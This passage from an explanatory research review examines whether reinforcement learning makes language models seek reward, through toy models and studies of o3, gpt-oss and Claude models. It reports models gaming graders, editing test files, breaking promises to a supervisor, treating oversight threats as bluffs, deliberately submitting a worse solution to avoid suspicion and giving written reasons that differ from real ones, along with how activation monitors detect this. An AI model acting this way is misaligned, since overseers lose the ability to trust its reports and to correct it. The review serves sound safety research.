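Turner had answered a simpler version of the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training that selects for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so an agent that seeks reward has no advantage over one that seeks red objects.

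Turner also argued from evolution that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues it. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including those it shares with relatives. Yet it produced people who want food, friends and sex, and who mostly don't try to maximize their genetic fitness.

The red object is a good answer when reward and the goal always coincide, as they do for the sum of primes. With a wrong test they differ, and training then selects more strongly for reward than for doing the task. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden imagined a model trained on human ratings that can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest. He thought such small gaps make it less plausible that the model would settle on anything other than reward or something very close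 to it. Steve Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward need not decide the outcome. For example, regularization, meaning any training pressure toward simpler solutions, could favor the policy that earns a little less.

The evolution analogy carries over only partly to language models. Christiano thought that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Also, for nearly all of human history nobody had a concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make people act on one, whereas a pretrained language model has been trained on text about reward before its first reinforcement learning update. The analogy is therefore good evidence that selection can produce substitutes for the thing it selects for, but weak evidence about a learner that already has a concept of that thing. Turner later acknowledged the same gap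 in his argument about timing.

### Why the two sides can accept the same update rule

Both sides can accept the update rule. In $p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_0)$, Turner's argument is mostly about $p$, since training can't do much with a thought that the model hardly ever has. The selection argument is mostly about the difference between $Q_1$ and $Q_0$, which keeps reinforcing the thought for as long as training lasts. Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* puts the burden of proof on the optimists. It argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game, meaning not to do whatever scores best, is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. The essay asks for a record of successful predictions of that kind before trusting the claim.

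A theorem in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows where each side is right. It applies to a model that is a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Each policy has its own score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. The paper proves that under the exact policy gradient, every policy that earns less than the best one eventually vanishes, and that if two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts out more common keeps pulling further ahead, as long as some other policy earns less.

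The second effect can be large. Suppose one motive accounts for 2% of a model's attempts and another for 1%, both lead to success equally reliably, and all other attempts fail. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, the first motive accounts for about 97% of its attempts and the second for only 2%. The first motive's lead grew, even though both were equally successful, because each update was proportional to how often the model already acted on the motive.

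This is consistent with the earlier result that an idle remark gets no push on average, because the model faces a different kind of choice. Whether to write an idle remark is a separate choice, and the chance of success is the same either way. In the theorem, the two motives compete with failure as well as with each other, and each motive has its own score. Geodesic, who give another proof of the theorem, note that the result depends on this way of setting up the scores and ask whether it holds in others. A language model might choose its motive first and its answer afterwards, in which case two equally successful motives would get no push relative to each other.

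Barzdukas and colleagues also tried this with Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They first trained it to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B", and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions themselves were identical. After this training, the model picked each name about half the time.

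They then ran reinforcement learning on prompts marked A, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although it could still answer the questions. Training on B instead made the model become Bob. The same thing happened in another version, where the characters had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

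Reinforcement learning spread a whole disposition because of the reward it earned on the training prompts, and this included a habit of refusing that earned nothing there. This supports the selection side's view that patterns compete for reward. But the researchers had installed both characters beforehand, each at about 50%, so the experiment doesn't address Turner's doubt about whether a model would have a disposition to pursue reward in the first place.

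The theorem also assumes unlimited training, but real training runs end. Someone can therefore accept the proof and still expect the model to end up with honest habits, because it rarely thinks about the grader, because the grader is accurate enough, or because the run ends before rare thoughts about the grader become common.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026), a post on the same forum as Turner's essay, estimates such rates. Its toy model divides all rollouts into those where the model reasons about reward and acts on it, and those where it doesn't. For each training environment, meaning one kind of task together with its grader, let $p$ be the share of rollouts with reward reasoning. Let $S$ be the success rate of these rollouts and $L$ the success rate of the others. The post calls $L$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and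 may be useless in the next. The expected reward is

$$pS + (1-p)L.$$

The policy gradient can raise this in three ways. It can make reward reasoning more common, make the model better at using it, or improve the local skill. If a separate score controls each of the three quantities through a logistic curve, the pushes on the scores are

$$p(1-p)(S-L), \qquad p\,S(1-S), \qquad (1-p)\,L(1-L).$$

The first is the earlier formula for a written remark, with the skill gap $S - L$ in place of $Q_1 - Q_0$. The other two depend on practice. If the model reasons about reward in 1% of its rollouts, only those rollouts help it get better at reasoning about reward. Each skill also has a learnability, a factor that affects how fast the model acquires it.

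Suppose a model starts out reasoning about reward in 1% of rollouts, and succeeds 80% of the time when it does and 40% of the time otherwise. With equal learnabilities, the push on reward reasoning is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.00396. The push on the local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.2376, which is 60 times as large. In the equations, reward reasoning rises only from 1% to about 1.01% of rollouts by the time the local skill catches up at 80%, and then declines.

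Training in several environments can change this through transfer, the extent to which learning in one environment carries over to others. Suppose the model trains in 60 unrelated environments, and the tendency to reason about reward transfers perfectly while local skills don't transfer at all. Reward reasoning then gets 60 small pushes, for a total of 0.2376, which equals the push each local skill gets from its own environment.

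They are even only at the start, because the skill gap shrinks as the local skills improve. If neither the local skills nor the skill of reasoning about reward transfers, reward reasoning peaks at about 6% of rollouts with 60 environments and then fades, but with 80 environments it takes over. If only the skill of reasoning about reward transfers, and does so perfectly, 60 environments are enough for reward reasoning to take over. If the local skills also transferred perfectly, adding environments would strengthen both sides equally and leave the ratio at 60 to 1.

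The number of environments that makes the first pushes even is

$$N = \frac{L(1-L)}{p\,(S-L)}.$$

A starting rate of 0.1% instead of 1% raises $N$ from 60 to 600. $N$ also rises to 600 if reward reasoning gives an advantage of 40 percentage points in only one environment out of ten and none in the rest, because the average gap is then 4 points. Adding environments with ambiguous instructions or faulty tests would therefore reinforce reward reasoning much more than adding mathematics problems with accurate graders, which would have little effect however varied the problems were.

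The push on reward reasoning catches up with the push on the local skill in the fewest environments when tasks are very hard. If the local skill starts at a 1% success rate instead of 40%, the push on it falls to about 0.0098, because the model almost never succeeds with it. The push on reward reasoning rises to 0.0078. The two are then close even in a single environment, provided that reward reasoning still succeeds 80% of the time.

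The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same pattern. They include up to 10,000 environments that differ in their starting rates, skills and similarity to one another, under three assumptions about how similar environments tend to be. Reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed, and the relationship was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. This supports Turner's own remark that a broad curriculum might strengthen thinking about reward from many tasks at once.

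### What the toy model leaves out

The post calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic. A real rollout may combine a passing thought about the grader with a lot of ordinary work, but the toy model treats every rollout as either using reward reasoning or not. It also assumes that training on rollouts without reward reasoning doesn't improve rollouts with it, although a model that learns to program should program better in both. The post notes that correcting this would favor reward-seeking, because rollouts with reward reasoning would also benefit from what the model learned in the others. The toy model also assumes that both kinds of rollout can reach a perfect score, that training effects from different environments add up, and that the model trains in all the environments at once.

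One commenter wanted the model to account for how hard skills are to learn. A single general skill that can replace a hundred local ones should win because it is easier to learn, even when the model hardly ever uses it at first. The same commenter raised the opposite possibility, that reward-seeking depends on local skill. Knowing that hidden tests cover empty lists doesn't help a model that can't write the function. If reasoning about reward always depends on local skill in this way, the model may do better to improve the local skill and skip the reasoning. Another reader noted that thinking about a specific task might bring effective strategies to mind more readily than thinking about reward does.

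A skill can be general without being reward-seeking. Arithmetic transfers across many environments and has nothing to do with graders, yet the equations apply to it just as well. They describe how any widely useful way of thinking can spread, and they distinguish reward reasoning from other general skills only if it gives an advantage in many environments where those skills don't.

A longer exchange in the comments concerned what counts as reward-seeking. The post's author explained that it meant thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it, whether the model thinks about what the grader wants or about a number in the computer's memory. One reader objected that this merged the question of whether an agent plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as something it can tamper with. A planner could accept the grading as fixed and look for the best way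 to score under it, while an agent with no foresight could drift into tampering through trial and error. The author's category is broad enough to include a model that guesses what output a test suite requires for an empty list, so a win for reward-seeking in the toy model need not mean that the AI values reward.

The post reports no experiments on language models. It proposes training small models to have a known skill gap and starting rate, then running reinforcement learning in one environment and in several, to test whether the equations describe what happens. Until someone does this, the figure of 60 environments is best read as an illustration of how the quantities trade off.

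### Changing the starting rate before reinforcement learning

There is direct evidence that training data can change one of the toy model's quantities, the starting rate. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether documents about reward hacking make a model trained on them more likely to think about reward. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents. One set described a fictional world where Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and the other a world where Claude never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of a model doing it.

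The researchers trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cut corners. In one task, the models had to list possible political donors and were told that only the number of names and the donors' wealth would count. The models could reason in a scratchpad that the instructions described as hidden from oversight. Another language model checked the scratchpads for reasoning about maximizing reward.

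| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude always hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in a series of internal models | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The percentages are the share of responses with such reasoning. Behavior also changed, but less. Reward hacking in the XL model rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents that described hacking, and fell to 3.5% after the others. In Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the former and fell to 2.9% after the latter.

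The XL model thought about reward more often even after reading documents that said Claude never hacks. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the documents' claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. The model had apparently learned from the documents to think about reward while becoming less inclined to hack.

If Haiku's other quantities matched the worked example, raising the starting rate from 0.1% to 4.5% would cut the number of environments needed to balance the pushes from 600 to about 13. They surely don't match exactly, but a higher starting rate would reduce the number needed whatever their values.

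Realistic further training undid much of the change. After either imitation training or reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, the models no longer tried to overwrite the tests in programming problems at a measurable rate. With most methods, reasoning about reward remained only slightly above its near-zero baseline. More of it persisted after the versions of reinforcement learning that let the grader see the scratchpad.

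Another experiment suggests that models that rarely reason about reward can still differ in what they learn next. The researchers trained models by imitation to be helpful, and afterward all of them rarely reasoned about reward, whichever documents they had read. They then applied reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both proper solutions and hacks. Every model hacked more, but the models that had read about a reward-hacking Claude also reasoned about reward far more often than the rest, even though the grader rewarded the same things for all of them. The documents may have left those models with a slightly higher starting rate of reward reasoning, or made the skill easier for them to learn. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

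The documents were much more concentrated than the discussion of reward hacking in ordinary pretraining data, which is sparse and mixed with other text. The set about a hacking Claude contained 150 million tokens, and the researchers trained the models on it three times, in one block at the end of pretraining. Most of the change in hacking came within the first 59 million tokens. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and see no immediate safety concern for the models of the time, though they expect that more capable models could pick up such effects from ordinary data.

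## Whether beliefs about the grader change what models do

A model can notice that something will score its work, and write about the scoring at length, without its reward concept affecting what it does. Hu and colleagues' documents made models write about reward more often, but a count of such remarks can't show whether they changed many decisions. To test that, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its actions change too. Before anyone did this, there was good evidence that models reason about graders unprompted. The most detailed evidence comes from one training run at OpenAI.

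### Grader reasoning during o3's training

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of its reasoning model o3 by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They examined checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story in its prompt. It can be wrong about the scoring, and it doesn't have to decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

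They ran the checkpoints on two sets of tests. The alignment tests give a model the chance to lie, cheat or underperform on purpose. They came from earlier work with Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The capability tests are hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training run included no alignment environments. On the capability tests, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by an automated monitor that read the reasoning, rose on both sets. So the model was not just repeating a learned phrase about alignment tests everywhere.

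In one of the tests, Log Falsification, an agent records readings above a permitted limit and can falsify the logs to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention graders, can't explain the rise.

The reasoning also depended on the consequences of the score. In one version of a test, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the other version, it was told that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. Both versions mentioned the evaluation, so the mention alone didn't cause the increase.

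When asked about more ordinary work, the researchers described the model as similarly preoccupied with graders when it fixed bugs in a codebase. It speculated about what hidden tests would check and how somebody had probably built the grader. They saw almost none of this on very simple Python exercises, in single questions about AI research, or in a set of about 100 tasks in which the user explicitly permits something that looks risky, such as deleting a directory. The one exception in that last set was a request for a convincing phishing email for a training course.

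Their informal rule of thumb is to imagine a model that has only ever seen tasks with rewarded outcomes, and to ask when thinking about the grader would have helped it. The rule fits the difference between adding up primes and guessing what a hidden test expects for an empty list. Thinking about the grader would also help little when an exercise is very easy or permission is clear. Nobody has tested the rule.

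Searching the reasoning for the word "reward" would have missed much of this. As training went on, the model wrote more often about "watchers", a "scoreboard" or an "aggregator", and increasingly used these terms to mean something outside the scenario. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything to do with evaluation or deception. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to find these terms.

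In the study's test where the model could falsify its answers to a survey, reasoning about oversight and reward grew considerably, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking in the training environments also stayed very rare throughout. These counts are compatible with two explanations. The reasoning might have earned reward in legitimate ways, such as by improving the model's guesses about hidden tests, or it might have spread because it shares weights with useful deliberation, as an idle remark can.

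Safety training had mixed effects. Between the last capabilities checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell only slightly on an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test that rewards deliberate failure, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of attempts, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI notes that the model may have learned to behave well there for good reasons, or may have stopped writing the metagaming down. Metagaming is rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

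### Why the written reasons don't settle it

Readers can seldom tell from the chain of thought in these transcripts which thought decided the model's action. The late o3 checkpoint goes back and forth between theories of what the environment rewards, and calls the same thing an evaluation in one sentence and a training environment in the next. The transcripts fit several incompatible explanations of the model's behavior. In some attempts at the test that rewards failure, it reasoned that it should fail on purpose to show that it was cunning enough to do so, but experiments that varied the prompt didn't clearly confirm that this reasoning caused the failures.

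Actions can also depend on the grader when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. Apollo Research and OpenAI used a language model to label transcripts from a set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. For two o3 checkpoints, it labeled 30–32% of transcripts as containing written reasoning about the grader, and 39–42% as having final actions that seemed aimed at the grader. The labels are noisy, so the difference is only a rough sign that some actions were aimed at the grader without any written reasoning about it.

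In the same tests, when the model could run commands, it searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, and more often at the late checkpoint. Such a search is harder to dismiss than a mention of the grader, although an agent exploring its workspace for ordinary reasons may also find a grading script and open it.

### The odd-or-even number environment

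*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion to the metagaming study, uses a setup with almost nothing in it except a conflict between an instruction and a reward. The model is told to output, for example, an even number, while a field elsewhere in the prompt attaches a reward to odd numbers. The experimenters call it gaming when the model follows the field.

The late checkpoint gamed more than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. Rewording the instructions changed the rates a lot, but the late checkpoint still gamed the most. Over training, the model increasingly followed the field when it was named "reward", "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow the field when it was named "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". A model that just acts on any conspicuous hint would have treated all these names alike.

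The experimenters then made the hint harder to use by encoding it in brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language that consists of eight punctuation marks. By the end of the run, the model decoded the hint in its reasoning, without running any code, and followed it.

The researchers also told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, in increasingly emphatic terms, that they didn't want it to. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. Telling it what percentage of responses somebody would check changed its behavior only somewhat, and it sometimes gamed even when a check was almost certain. When told that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes concluded that this was a bluff, reasoning that the dataset was too big for anyone to review.

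This comes closer to showing that beliefs about reward change actions, because the experimenters varied what the prompt said about reward and the model's actions varied with it. But it is hard to know what the model believed. Asking for one thing and rewarding another is strange, so a model might reasonably guess that the user really wants the rewarded number. The explicit prohibitions make this guess less likely but don't rule it out, since a model that thinks a threat is a bluff could think the same of a prohibition. *A Toy Environment* warns against assuming that the model takes statements in the prompt at face value.

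### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to get around this problem by changing the model's beliefs before the test begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Their definition covers any grader, including a test's scoring program or a monitor in deployment, and doesn't distinguish between valuing reward for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else.

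Their method builds on synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model trains on invented documents that present some claim as true, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. For example, the claim might be that OpenAI's automatic code graders give higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, than to ordinary loops. After training, the model tends to recall this as a fact, so the test prompt needn't mention graders. The documents describe only what the graders reward and never show a model complying, because the trained model might just imitate that behavior.

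In early experiments, the researchers instilled a belief about one party at a time. This didn't work because a model could infer one party's preferences from another's. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply and wrote comprehensions, which could easily have been mistaken for loyalty to the EU. Similarly, a model that is told what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer it too, and write comprehensions to please the users.

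They therefore added a second authority with the opposite preference, so that the model can't satisfy both. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If $f$ stands for comprehensions and $\neg f$ for loops, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority.

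If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model influenced by neither the grader nor users has a gap of zero, because its default coding style affects both copies equally. A model that follows users over the grader has a negative gap.

For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 80% and a rise from 80% to 94% each multiply the odds by about four, so they count about equally on this scale.

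The researchers used three Python style choices that don't affect whether the code works: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Each authority had about 4,600 documents for each preference, and the researchers matched the amount of text almost exactly so that the model wasn't trained more on one authority than another.

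*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, distinguishes this measure from metagaming. A model can think hard about oversight and then ignore what the grader rewards, or act against it. A model can also follow the grader without metagaming if the prompt describes how the grader works.

### Testing the measure on models with known loyalties

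The researchers built three models that each favored a known authority, because nobody knows in advance whose wishes an ordinary model follows. They started with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, and put it in a workspace where the user, the grader and the leadership had different preferences. For each authority, they told the model to serve it, kept the attempts in which the model did so, and rewrote the reasoning so that serving this authority appeared to be the model's own aim. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on the edited attempts. When asked directly whom they optimized for, the models named their intended authority on 99% of questions for the grader, 94% for the leadership and 82% for users.

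On short Python problems, the measure identified the right authority for all three models. For the grader's model, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 points for comprehensions. On three harder sets of coding tasks, the measure still identified the right authority for the grader's and the leadership's models, but on average it showed the users' model slightly favoring the grader.

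Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the users' model rather than to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the users' model had learned its loyalty least well, though it had moved toward users compared with the original. Their explanation is reasonable, but it makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret, because a model that says it serves users, and mostly does, can still be measured as a mild reward-seeker. It is more informative to compare the gap across versions of the same model.

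### The grader's growing influence in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to four checkpoints from the o3 capabilities training that the metagaming study had examined. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets placed the code inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor, but only the code's style was scored.

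Averaged over all the tasks, the gap between the grader and each other authority grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so training had not made the model more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about broken promises. The evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks, and the gap between the grader and users probably shrank on one of them.

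Style habits are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model can finish a coding task only with a certain editing tool. To get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The figures are the share of attempts in which the model made the promise and broke it.

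| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that its answers usually get graded on whether the tests pass, and it makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this transcript because it is clear, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

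The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it had read any documents, so the larger change is the fall to 9%. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made a model without safety training keep its word most of the time, whereas believing that the leadership demands honesty had little effect. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, probably because they all discussed honesty and reminded the model of it. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either copy's rate alone.

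A second honesty test, based on Log Falsification, gave the same pattern of a small gap early in training and a large one late.

### After training in reward hacking

If the measure captures reward-seeking, it should be higher in models that have learned to cheat their graders. Redwood Research supplied two such models, which Højmark and colleagues had no part in training. One is based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to edit the test files through reinforcement learning on programming problems.

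On short Python problems, the average gap in favor of whichever style the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacks. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more explicitly, which is consistent with its larger rise.

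The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model changes its loops based on a grader's preferences. At least in gpt-oss-120b, training on one exploit seems to have given beliefs about the grader more influence over unrelated choices. The increase was smaller and less consistent on some other tasks, and Kimi's gap on the broken-promises task was sometimes negative, with wide uncertainty.

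### Recall, prompts and other objections

A larger gap could mean that the belief about the grader is recalled more often, or that it has more influence once recalled. In the two-weight policy, the first is a change in $u$ and the second a change in $w$. When the researchers asked the four o3 checkpoints what the grader preferred, all answered about equally well, so the belief was stored equally well in each. But the late checkpoint mentioned it more often while working on tasks. On the ten ethical tasks, among the longest fifth of the chains of thought, about 1% mentioned the content of the documents at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one. On the four original sets of tasks, where the researchers sorted the mentions by authority, nearly all concerned the grader rather than users, leadership or EU law.

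To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference from the documents. The gap between the grader and each other authority still rose, with a probability of at least 99.7% in their statistical model. This suggests that the belief became more influential as well as easier to recall. However, the filter left little data. On the ten ethical tasks, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, and on several of them it kept none.

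A version of the method that takes less compute produced a different result. Instead of fine-tuning, the researchers stated the conflict in the prompt, for example that the grader rewards double quotation marks and the leadership prefers single ones. This detected grader-following in both the early and late checkpoints, but no increase between them. For some positions in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other tests stated or hinted at the reward in the prompt or the workspace, including a version of the odd-or-even task. The early checkpoint was higher on two, the late one was higher on two, and they tied on one.

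Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint more often recognizes such prompts as tests, which muddles its answers. It also follows instructions in prompts less reliably in general. Results from GPT-5.5, a later model, give some support to the first explanation. With the conflict in the user's message, its gaps in favor of the grader were 19 and 40 points, but they turned slightly negative when the researchers began the message with a short label suggesting a hidden task.

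Still, they reject the prompt method in favor of fine-tuning partly because only fine-tuning shows the increase they expected. Clear cases of o3 spotting the test and then choosing against the grader were rare. They concede that the prompt tests would give much the same signals whether or not reward-seeking had grown. The claim that it grew in o3 therefore depends mostly on the fine-tuned copies.

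The result also may not extend to other models or tasks, because it comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to instill the intended belief. Fine-tuning might also change the model in other ways. And the researchers haven't tested the grader against an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, so a model that is better at programming may just treat graders as more relevant to code than users or executives are.

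One reader thought it odd to choose leaders with strong opinions about quotation marks as the rival authority, since a model might not take them seriously. The researchers had checked something similar by asking two checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The later checkpoint rated them slightly less realistic, by about the same amount for every authority. The researchers call this weak evidence because a model's rating of a document needn't match how deeply it absorbs the document in training. The reader also noted that they examined only the model's behavior, not its internal representations.

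### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models, and describes several cases in its system cards, which are its reports on new models. Højmark and colleagues write that, according to the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. According to the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

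Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has the most detailed measurements. The two are the same model with different safeguards. The researchers studied grader awareness in another version of that model, whose differences from the released one could change the results considerably.

They mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a network's activations in words. They took activations from 50 random tokens in each episode of coding training, had the autoencoder describe them, and used Claude to judge whether the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader. They distinguish nominal awareness, in which the model only recognizes that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's text.

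Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit a grader that is itself a language model. Both kinds of awareness were much more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind rarely occurred elsewhere. Thinking about the grader should help a model get more reward in the high-risk environments, because the reward depends partly on the grader's assessment of the model's conduct.

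Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce false statements, so the researchers checked the result using directions in the model's activations. They found these directions by comparing a statement that the assistant is writing code with statements that it is writing code in training and will be graded. Activations lay further along these directions in the high-risk environments, and further still in the episodes where the autoencoder had detected grader awareness. The researchers also looked for this awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but didn't find it. They suspect the concept is too complex for the features they had.

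Three measures of awareness rose over training in the high-risk environments: nominal awareness, exploitative awareness, and the rate at which a monitor of the written reasoning flagged references to guidelines that didn't exist. Nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did, so the written reasoning alone would have revealed only a small part of the change.

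### Steering against grader awareness

To test whether the model used this awareness, Anthropic subtracted the grader-awareness directions from the model's activations while it worked in a sample of the high-risk environments. The subtraction was weak enough that the model's text hardly got worse. As a control, they used an irrelevant direction, the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

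With less grader awareness, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or say that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell, most of all with the direction that most specifically described exploiting a judge. The researchers saw little change in how the model solved the programming problems. In those environments, the trained model therefore used its awareness of the grader mainly in how it presented its work. However, the directions may also represent other things, such as how formal or self-conscious the text is.

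The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts of real work at Anthropic. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real work, the same habits of presentation became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore contribute to these habits. Anthropic found no sign that grader awareness was making the model seriously misaligned. It didn't run the most direct test, which would be to increase grader awareness and see whether the model cheated more.

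In one episode from Claude Mythos 5, a coding agent's written reason for a choice may have differed from its actual one. The agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's version history, which the task didn't forbid it to consult. It took a name from the solution and wrote in its reasoning that the name was reasonably concise. The autoencoder described the activations at that point as reasoning that had to look like good engineering and not just like matching the grader. The agent's final report didn't mention the solution. These descriptions are sometimes wrong, so the episode is suggestive at most.

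Anthropic ran a related experiment on the model's awareness of being tested. Subtracting one of three directions clearly reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested and increased misaligned behavior in simulated conversations. But some of the unrelated control directions increased misaligned behavior by similar amounts, so the reduced awareness may explain only part of the increase. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them.

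### Whether influence came before growth

These experiments are strong evidence that reasoning about the grader affects what models do. But they all measure this influence after some reinforcement learning has already taken place, so none of them shows whether the reward concept grew stronger because it was already driving rewarded choices.

Training could have led to the late o3 checkpoint in at least three ways. First, beliefs about the grader may have guided some successful actions from the start, so that training strengthened whatever produced those actions. Turner's argument describes this route, and reward-seeking spreads this way in *Physics of RL*. Second, the concept may have been active without any influence until training connected it to actions it happened to accompany. Third, thoughts about the grader may have become more common because they share weights with careful checking,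 and gained influence only afterwards. The early checkpoint's 16-point gap shows that beliefs about the grader could already affect its choices, but that checkpoint came partway through the run.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure how active the concept is, and how much it influences actions, at closely spaced checkpoints starting before reinforcement learning. They would also have to train a second copy in which the concept can form but can't affect the choice of action. If the concept grew just as much in that copy, its influence on actions could not explain its growth. Wu and Tang came closest to this when they blocked the shortcut direction.

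## Habits, pursuit of reward and reward as a goal

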